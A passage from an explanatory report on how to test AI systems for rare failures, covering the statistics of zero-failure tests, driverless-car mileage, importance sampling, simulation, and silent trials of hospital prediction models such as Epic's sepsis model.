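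If a developer checked 20 such subgroups and the model were wrong on 5.8 percent of cases in every one, about one subgroup would still show no errors by luck. To be 95 percent confident in all 20 limits at once, the developer has to use about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, and so needs about 100 cases in each subgroup to keep the limit near 6 percent.

The calculation also treats the 50 images as 50 independent trials. Suppose a team took ten images on each of five foggy nights, and the model either succeeds on all ten images from a night or fails on all ten. The test then amounts to five trials, and the limit rises to 45 percent.

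Testers can also overlook failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If a hospital learns of only half of a model's missed diagnoses, finding none in $n$ cases supports an upper limit of $6/n$ on the rate of missed diagnoses.

Some safety targets are far too strict to verify with this kind of testing. If an error rate of one in a billion means failures per flight hour, verifying it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for about 340 years. More modest targets are feasible to test. Pai's warning system for No Entry signs is allowed to miss about one sign in 5,000, so 15,000 signs in a row without a miss would be enough. At two signs per flight, that is 7,500 flights.

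### Fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a driverless fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

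Even a very safe fleet would often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it has a 78 percent chance of at least one. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for tests that allow some failures.

| What the test must show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
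|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the fleet is really 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the bottom row come from

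$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the fleet's true rate. Setting $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.645$ limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5 percent, and setting $z_{1-\beta} = 0.842$ gives an 80 percent chance of recognising a fleet that is safer. Leaving out the second value reduces the distance to about 5 billion miles, but a safer fleet would then pass only half the time. Small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator. If the fleet is only 5 percent better, the test takes 215 billion miles.

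Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. The formula relies on an approximation that needs about 30 deaths, so it does not suit a fleet far safer than human drivers, but an exact calculation is simple. Two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles would show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers would achieve that result about 87 percent of the time.

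### Driverless miles so far

In 2016 such distances looked out of reach. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its figures through March add up to 220.6 million, so it drove about 51 million of those miles from April through June. At that pace, Waymo alone would have passed 275 million miles in early July and reached about 320 million by the end of September.

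Human drivers with the 2013 death rate would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in Dallas that August, in which, according to the headline, another car hit the man first. Neither report suggests that the Waymo car caused the initial collision, but Kalra and Paddock's human rate counts every death regardless of fault. If the test counts one death, the distance needed to match the human rate rises from 275 million to 435 million miles.

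The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the driverless fleet. When two human drivers have a fatal collision, the human death rate includes the miles of both cars, but when a human driver has one with a Waymo car, a simple count divides the whole death by Waymo's miles alone. Waymo therefore compares the number of its cars in crashes with the number of human-driven cars in crashes. It publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one.

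Counting all these miles together treats them as independent trials, which they are not. Every car with the same software has the same faults, and a thousand trips through one junction on clear afternoons reveal much less than a thousand trips through different junctions. So a clean record may look stronger than it is, as with the ten images from each foggy night.

It also assumes that the software stayed the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and says that separating them would leave too few for firm conclusions. If only the 51 million miles of one quarter counted, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 5.9 per 100 million miles even with no deaths, more than five times the human rate. Releases can change important behaviour. Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and federal investigators later began examining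 whether the update had worked, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of an earlier version's behaviour presumably survives an update, so its miles provide some evidence about the new version, but statistics alone cannot determine how much.

A fair comparison also requires similar roads. The human rate of 1.09 covers the whole country, including freeways, country roads and snow. Waymo's published comparisons cover only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, and it paused its freeway service in May 2026. Its cars also often drive with nobody inside who could die in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

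The human rate is uncertain. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, and it is lower still if motorcycles are left out. Showing that a system matches a lower rate takes more test miles.

### Evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on what assessors believed before testing. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a test with no failures gives almost the same upper limit as the rule of three. This prior is absurd for deaths per mile, because it implies a 50% chance that the car kills someone at least once every two miles on average. Engineers usually know more about the failure rate than this prior assumes, from design analysis, simulation and earlier releases.

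It is much harder to turn this knowledge into a full probability distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the need for one. Assessors state a single belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. If $\theta$ is the stated confidence and $p^*$ the rate that the test is meant to rule out, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p^*$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p^*$ is then at least

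$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta\, e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-np^*}}$$

Assessors who start out 90 percent confident that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate need about 76 million miles without a death to become 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start at 50 percent, they need 300 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. If they start at 10 percent, they need 524 million.

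The method therefore shortens testing only for people who already have good reason to trust the car, and the company that built it is likely to be more confident than its regulator. If the company publishes the calculation, it must at least state its starting confidence as a number that others can challenge.

If a single death occurs during testing, the least favourable prior puts the favourable 90 percent of the probability at a failure rate of exactly zero. A car with that rate could not have had a fatal crash, so the death rules it out and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To get a useful answer, assessors also have to state the lowest failure rate they consider believable.

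### Situations that have not yet occurred

None of these calculations needs a list of situations, but developers may also want to know how often their system will meet a kind of situation that is not in their data at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for such problems while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a sample contains $N$ observations and $N_1$ types that occur exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is

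$$\Pr(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

We can see why by removing one observation from the sample at random. Its type is missing from the rest exactly when that type occurred only once, and the chance of picking such an observation is $N_1/N$.

Suppose a carmaker sorts 100,000 recorded scenes into types and finds 200 types that occur only once, such as a sofa in the road or a horse at a petrol station. The estimated share of future scenes whose type is missing from the recordings is $200/100{,}000$, or about one in 500. A system that encounters 1,000 scenes a day would see about two of these.

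The carmaker can repeat the calculation as the recordings grow, to check whether more driving is still reducing the problem. If 200,000 scenes contain only 20 types that occur once, the estimate falls to one in 10,000, and the search for new types is close to finished. If they contain 380 such types, the estimate has barely moved, as expected if Koopman is right about the heavy tail.

However, this number can easily be misleadingly low. If recordings are cut into half-second snapshots, one sofa in the road may appear in ten snapshots in a row, so its type no longer counts as occurring once. Each encounter should therefore count as one observation. The number also depends on how finely people divide situations into types, since "obstacle in road" groups a sofa with a mattress. A new situation is also not necessarily dangerous, because the car may simply stop for the sofa.

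### Choosing the test cases

Developers can learn more from a limited number of tests by including rare cases more often than they occur in use. Team B's images in the earlier example are a *stratified* test set, with a fixed number of cases from each group of conditions. If a condition makes up 0.5 percent of use, developers need 300 cases of it without an error to support a claim that its error rate is below 1 percent. A random collection would need about 60,000 images to include that many cases.

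Stratifying can make the overall estimate less precise. Team A's 1,000 random images estimate the model's overall error rate with a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points. Team B's standard error is 0.55 points after weighting, because only a quarter of its 1,000 images show the clear days that make up most driving. But Team B knows the error rate on foggy nights to within a few points.

*Importance sampling* extends this idea to situations that do not divide neatly into groups. Developers draw test cases from a distribution $Q$ that favours dangerous situations, and then correct for having done so:

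$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\frac{\Pr(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)$$

Each test case has a weight of $\Pr(x)/Q(x)$. Suppose developers draw half of their test images from foggy nights and half from ordinary use. Foggy nights make up one in 1,000 images in use but about half of the test images, so each foggy-night image gets a weight of about 0.002. A test of 1,000 images would include about 500 foggy nights and, at an error rate of 60 percent, 300 errors on them. Those errors add $300 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 0.06 percentage points, to the estimated overall error rate, which is the correct amount. With ordinary sampling, developers would need about 500,000 images to get as many foggy nights.

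The half of the tests drawn from ordinary use keeps any weight from exceeding 2, which protects the estimate if the developers have guessed wrong about where the danger lies. Without that half, a common situation that they hardly ever test could carry an enormous weight, and one unexpected failure there would change the whole result.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a procedure that also automates the search for danger. A statistical model predicts where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies and how uncertain each prediction is. Developers use the model to choose tests near the boundary, then update it with the results. Next, they sample heavily from the region that looks dangerous while keeping a share of ordinary cases. They weight the outcomes to correct for this uneven sampling and calculate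 an upper limit on the failure rate at a confidence level such as 99.9 percent. Researchers tried the method in simulation on a car following another that brakes abruptly, and on a drone that must stay within a range of heights. In both cases, the limits were tighter than those from the same kind of random testing without the search.

Both examples are simple compared with city traffic. In a long scene, other road users make many decisions, and the scene's weight is the product of their weights. If each of 20 decisions can double or halve the weight, scenes can differ in weight by a factor of about a trillion, and a handful of them will dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng say importance sampling can become severely inefficient for this reason, and that many existing methods only handle short scenes with few moving objects.

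Feng and colleagues tried to solve this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the network controls the vehicles around the car under test and learns when a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply, is most informative. To counter the curse of rarity, the researchers removed the uneventful moments from its training data and joined up the critical ones. During a test, the other vehicles drive normally except at selected moments, so few decisions affect the weight of a scene.

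The researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If a similar speed-up applied to fatal crashes, 275 million miles of testing would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the result would be valid only for the traffic in their model. The method also varies what other drivers do, so it tests the car's decisions much more than its ability to recognise a pedestrian in fog.

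### Do simulated failures match real ones?

All of these savings are greatest in simulation, where a crash does no damage and a computer can run thousands of scenes at once. DNV says its guarantee then depends on whether the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and whether the assumed conditions of use are right. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulations can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. The simulated road users are a weak point because developers model their behaviour from data that contain few dangerous moments.

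Waymo has run its software through reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes, which often involve speeding or drinking. It is weaker evidence about overall safety, because the reconstructions include only crashes that people had. A driverless car could crash for other reasons, as the Uber car did when it kept losing track of a woman it had detected seconds earlier. The 82 percent also can't be checked against real outcomes, because no Waymo car was at those scenes.

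Developers can check a simulator directly by running the same scenes in it and on a test track. The more serious mismatch is a scene that is safe in simulation but ends in a crash on the track, because testing in simulation alone would miss the danger. A simulated crash that does not happen on the track only wastes an engineer's time. The rule of three also limits what this check can show. If 20 scenes that were safe in simulation are also safe on the track, up to 14 percent of such scenes could still fail there.

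Since 2025, companies have increasingly produced rare scenes with *world models*, neural networks that learn from recordings how scenes look and change, and then generate new ones. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for several car camera views at once, and the Waymo World Model (2026) generates lidar data as well as camera images. A developer can ask for a flooded street or an animal on the motorway without building the scene by hand.

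Such scenes can expose faults, but deriving a failure rate from them is difficult. Importance sampling requires the probability of each scene in actual use, and nobody knows how often a given flooded street occurs. A generated scene may also lack what the developer asked for. Cooke and colleagues had this problem with lung nodules in generated X-rays, and a driving model could also leave out the detail that makes a scene dangerous.

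The older objection to simulation is that it omits whatever its builders did not imagine. If nobody thought of salt on the lens, a hand-built simulator will not include it, and a million simulated miles will not reveal the problem. World models partly solve this problem because they can learn things nobody listed from recordings. But they have few examples of rare things to learn from, and if a company trains its driving software and its world model on the same recordings, both may have the same gaps. The test would then have the same weakness as one based on a random split of a single data set, because cases missing from the training data would probably be missing from the test too.

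Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other alternatives to road testing, but they expected considerable uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used. They suggested pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

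## What do silent trials and staged release reveal before full deployment?

Developers who can't prove in advance that a system rarely fails can still limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by releasing the system in stages, one of which is a pilot study. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposes phases for medical AI by analogy with drug trials, in which researchers give a new drug to a few people before giving it to many.

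### From stored data to full use

| Step | Faults it can newly expose | A result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Errors on cases like those in training | Too many errors, overall or in an important subgroup |
| Test at other sites | Dependence on one site's patients, equipment or record-keeping | A large drop in performance at a new site |
| Silent trial | Problems with live data, and changes since the training data were collected | Performance below a limit set beforehand, or inputs that arrive late or incomplete |
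| Supervised pilot | Outputs that users misread, ignore or trust too much | Users accept wrong outputs, or do worse than without the system |
| Limited release | Effects on workload, habits and outcomes | A serious injury traced to the system, or worse outcomes than at similar sites without it |
| Wider release | Local conditions and rare cases that the first sites lacked | A serious fault that could recur at other sites |

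Developers need to decide what results are acceptable before they see them, because a disappointing number is easy to explain away afterwards. After a bad result, the team can repair the model and continue, but it should repeat the step that exposed the fault, and usually the earlier ones too, in case the repair broke something else.

### Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals

Developers and hospitals sometimes take these steps in the wrong order. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported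 a large independent test of it.

The study tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The model had an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert at every score of 6 or more, it flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

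In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap between Epic's results and his team's. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well by that standard if it recognises patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh considers Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

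The test at another site therefore exposed a fault in the labels. Epic could have added patients from a hundred more hospitals and still missed it if it labelled them the same way. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which made its predictions even more likely to reflect what doctors already suspected. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

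Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In its statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said they had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before deployment. It also said they had picked a low threshold that suits a rapid response team but not attending physicians. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, and that customers could see its full formula.

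A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also miss more than 67 percent of the sepsis cases. It would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Finding the 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time would have been valuable, but staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged stays to do it, or 38 for each of those patients.

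### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced a fairly simple statistical formula with an ensemble of decision trees, adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, and let hospitals train the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after the switch to the new version. To compare the four systems, they chose the cutoff score at each that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

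| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The update performed better, but the best threshold differed greatly between sites even though each had trained the model on its own data. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

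Measured performance also depends heavily on how researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one. Nurses and doctors receive individual alerts, so the lower AUC is closer to their experience.

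*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools also did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own, and that their performance varied widely between hospitals. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of the sepsis model, while 95 used the second.

### How a silent trial works

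In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on its live records and stores each output with the time, but hides the outputs from the staff who treat patients. A separate team later compares the predictions with the outcomes. The model gets only the data available at the time, in whatever form they arrive, whereas stored records have usually had some cleaning and may include results that reached the record hours after they were needed.

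In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham before deciding whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from 2023. It then scored patients every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, and they analysed 198,494 visits.

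The model's AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, although the patients and scores were the same. Whether the model passes a hospital's test could easily depend on which definition the hospital chooses.

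The AUC was also lower among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, at 0.75 compared with 0.89 overall, even though this group included most of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher because about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day, and they are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The overall AUC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only the scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Keeping only the scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the overall AUC, so the evidence that the second version still follows doctors' suspicions is mixed.

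### The kidney trial

The clearest case of a silent trial preventing harm comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery and which would recover without it. Doctors usually follow these children with repeated scans for several years, sometimes adding tests that involve radiation and a urinary catheter. An accurate prediction could spare many of them those tests.

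The original data contained 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients. On a random fifth of these data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, detected 92 percent of the obstructed kidneys, and correctly classified 69 percent of the others as unobstructed. The hospital then ran it silently from August to December 2020, on 523 new observations. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified the kidney as obstructed in all 523 observations, but it was obstructed in only 136.

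The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42 percent instead of 36. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it.

| Change to the model or images | AUC in first silent trial |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Added the patient's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 |
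| Same, but with age set to zero | 0.57 |
| Same, but with side set to zero | 0.54 |
| Saved the new images as JPEGs | 0.84 |
| Saved the new images as JPEGs, and added age and side | 0.85 |

The file format therefore caused nearly all of the loss. Cropping the new images and adjusting their brightness in the same way as the old ones had not helped, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them had. Presumably the model had learned only from images with traces of JPEG compression and did not work without those traces. A random split of the original data could not have revealed this because both parts were in the same format.

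*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) says that the team could have saved time by reviewing differences between the populations before the silent trial. That seems only partly right. Such a review would have found the changes in age and side, which turned out to matter little, but it would have found the real cause only if someone had compared file types as well as patients.

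The team then retrained the model on the original and new data combined and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations. The version that used only images had an AUC of 0.92 and found 99 percent of the obstructed kidneys, but it cleared only 52 percent of the others, down from 69 percent in the original test. At those rates, only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged was obstructed. Because the model missed so few obstructed kidneys, it may still help decide which children can skip further tests, but a flag would be a poor reason to operate.

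Kwong and colleagues also checked the repaired model by sex, kidney side, ultrasound machine and postal code. It found at least 95 percent of the obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, but some groups were tiny. Only six observations of obstructed kidneys came from girls. The model found all six, but a sample that small is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 39 percent.

### A silent trial with no stopping rule

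*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay in hospital for more than three days. The model was right in 88 percent of cases in a test on past data. In a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London in 2024, it was right in 77.6 percent of 1,052 admissions.

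The error rate nearly doubled, from 12 to 22.4 percent, although the researchers describe the two results as consistent. The model correctly identified 70 percent of the short stays, down from 79 percent, and 82 percent of the long ones, down from 91 percent. Because accuracy fell for both, a change in the mix of short and long stays cannot explain the whole drop. A hospital planning its beds might well accept 77.6 percent accuracy, but nobody had published a minimum that the model had to meet.

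The same team ran a small pilot of a related tool in intensive care. For each of 25 new patients, the tool showed doctors three similar past cases. The doctors rated its usefulness at 4.23 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.41 two weeks later. With so few cases and such varied ratings, that difference could easily be chance. The team did learn that the doctors found the tool only moderately useful, which a silent trial could not have shown.

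Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review, published in *Nature Health*, in which Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found large differences in how researchers ran silent trials and what they measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but the reviewers belong to CANAIRI, a project that is writing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool.

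McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other terms for a silent trial. These varied names make past trials harder to find and compare. They see the lack of local evidence on performance and safety as a major gap in current practice.

### Shadow mode in cars

Carmakers can also run software in shadow mode while a person drives. In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described using it to develop a model that predicts when a car will cut in from the next lane. The model ran in customers' cars without controlling them, and engineers collected the cases it got wrong and retrained it. Shadow mode suits this task because each prediction can be checked within seconds, when the other car either cuts in or stays in its lane.

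Decisions about steering and braking are harder to check. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, the software may have detected a danger that the driver missed, or it may have reacted to a shadow. Someone has to work out which, and that takes a lot of time across millions of cars. If both miss a cyclist, their decisions match, so a search for disagreements won't find the mistake.

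Driving also differs from reading scans because each action affects what happens next. A patient's X-ray looks the same whatever a silent model predicts. But suppose driving software tends to steer slightly too far left. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the centre of the lane, so the software always starts from a good position and each error looks tiny. If the software were in control, the errors would add up, and it would soon have to recover from positions close to the next lane, which it may have had little training to do.

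Liu and Feng found no details of the method's performance in the research literature, so outsiders can't tell how often the software and the drivers disagree, how many disagreements are software errors, or how many would delay a release.

### Safety drivers and new cities

The next step is to let the software drive with a trained safety driver ready to take over. This exposes the accumulated errors that shadow mode misses. When the safety driver intervenes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed, so developers estimate this by simulating the seconds that follow. In 2020 Waymo published data on just over 6 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with safety drivers. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, of which 18 actually happened and 29 happened only in such simulations. More than half of the count therefore depended on how realistic the simulator was.

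This arrangement also relies on the safety driver to pay attention, which becomes harder as the software improves and interventions become rarer. The operator in the Tempe crash was not watching the road. A company that counts few interventions may have good software or an inattentive driver, so it needs to monitor the driver as well as the car.

Waymo generally enters a new city with people at the wheel, then removes them and carries its own employees, and finally opens the service to the public. According to its 2020 paper on safety methods, the company decides whether a system is ready for a particular operating domain by combining engineering judgment with the results of all its safety tests for that domain, including simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. In 2025, it published more detailed criteria for approving new software, including the predicted risk of collisions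 and compliance with traffic rules.

Stated criteria make it harder to ignore a bad result on any one of them. But Waymo has published far more about the kinds of evidence it considers than about the numbers that would stop a release. So outsiders can check whether it follows a sensible procedure, but mostly can't tell by how much a particular release passed.

Expanding city by city tests only the conditions in the cities chosen, so snow may remain untested for a long time. Some faults in ordinary situations also turn up late. School buses are common on American roads, yet Waymo's problem with stopped school buses became public after the company was already carrying passengers in several cities.

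### Effects that appear only in live use

A silent trial cannot show how people will act once they see a system's outputs, because it hides those outputs from them. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis. Doctors on their own recognise 90 in time, and a model flags 60, including five the doctors would miss. If the doctors remain as careful as before, the alerts raise the total to 95. If they start to examine only the patients the model flags, the total falls to 60. A silent trial would give the same results in both cases.

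*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical AI after development, found signs of *automation bias*, or excessive trust in a machine's output. It also found extra work for staff and tools that did not fit their routines. Only 18 studies met the review's criteria, and few of those followed systems in live use. The evidence about these effects is therefore thin, even though many hospitals already use such tools.

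People may also stop responding to a system that raises too many alarms. A silent trial can count the alerts, but it can't show how tired of them the staff will get. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

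Live use can also distort the measurements. The definition of sepsis in the four-site study required a culture and antibiotics, as well as organ damage. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have received neither, and the alert might then count as correct. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, and the useful alert counts as a false alarm.

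Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have made the second version look more accurate than it was. The first version ran silently during their study, so this could have affected only the second. The sepsis rate changed little after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. A hospital that skips the silent trial may be unable to run one later for the same reason.

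To measure how a system affects people, researchers need to compare those who use it with those who work without it. A hospital can switch the system on in one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. This spreads the risk and separates the system's effect from changes that affect every ward, such as a bad flu season.

### Missing outcomes and short trials

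A silent trial needs an outcome to compare with each prediction, but an outcome isn't always available. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much and is given to far fewer patients. If the model silently flags a patient who never has an echocardiogram, nobody learns whether it was right. The model is supposed to help these patients, since doctors already suspect a problem in those who get echocardiograms. The hospital could offer echocardiograms to a random sample of patients, but that would make the trial slower and more expensive.

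Outcomes can also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Some children with hydronephrosis have surgery only after years of scans. A model's prediction of obstruction may therefore look like a false alarm at the end of a short trial but prove correct when the child later needs surgery.

Short trials also include few rare cases. A trial of 1,052 admissions would probably include no patient with a heart condition that affects one admission in 5,000. Running the trial at several hospitals at once brings in more patients and more varied equipment, but it doesn't cover conditions that occur only at other times of year. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham found no decline in performance from one week to the next, but it ran from mid-March to the end of August and missed most of the flu season.

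## How can coverage be judged for a general-purpose language model?

Hospitals that test a sepsis model know what it is for, so they can work out which patients or seasons a trial has missed. This is much harder with a general-purpose language model. Developers train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then train it further to answer requests. People use these models to fix software, write wedding speeches and ask about chest pain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reported that 500 million people used its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, "across every culture and context". That description is too broad to serve as an operating domain because it doesn't exclude any cases.

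Without an operating domain, developers have no list of conditions to divide into cells and no target proportions to match. They could list uses instead, but users keep finding new ones. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

The leading developers also disclose little about their training data. Outsiders therefore can't check it for missing combinations, as Lanus and colleagues did with satellite images, or confirm that it doesn't contain the test questions. Medical researchers rarely avoid these problems by studying a specialised model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) counted 15,506 mentions of language models in medical papers, and only 1.6 percent were of models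 built for biomedical use.

### Exam questions and written cases

Testers can pick one field, such as medicine, and use a fixed benchmark for it. A common one is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. It is cheap to run, and every model gets the same questions. But an expert has already picked out and worded the relevant facts in each question, and the model only has to choose from a short list of answers.

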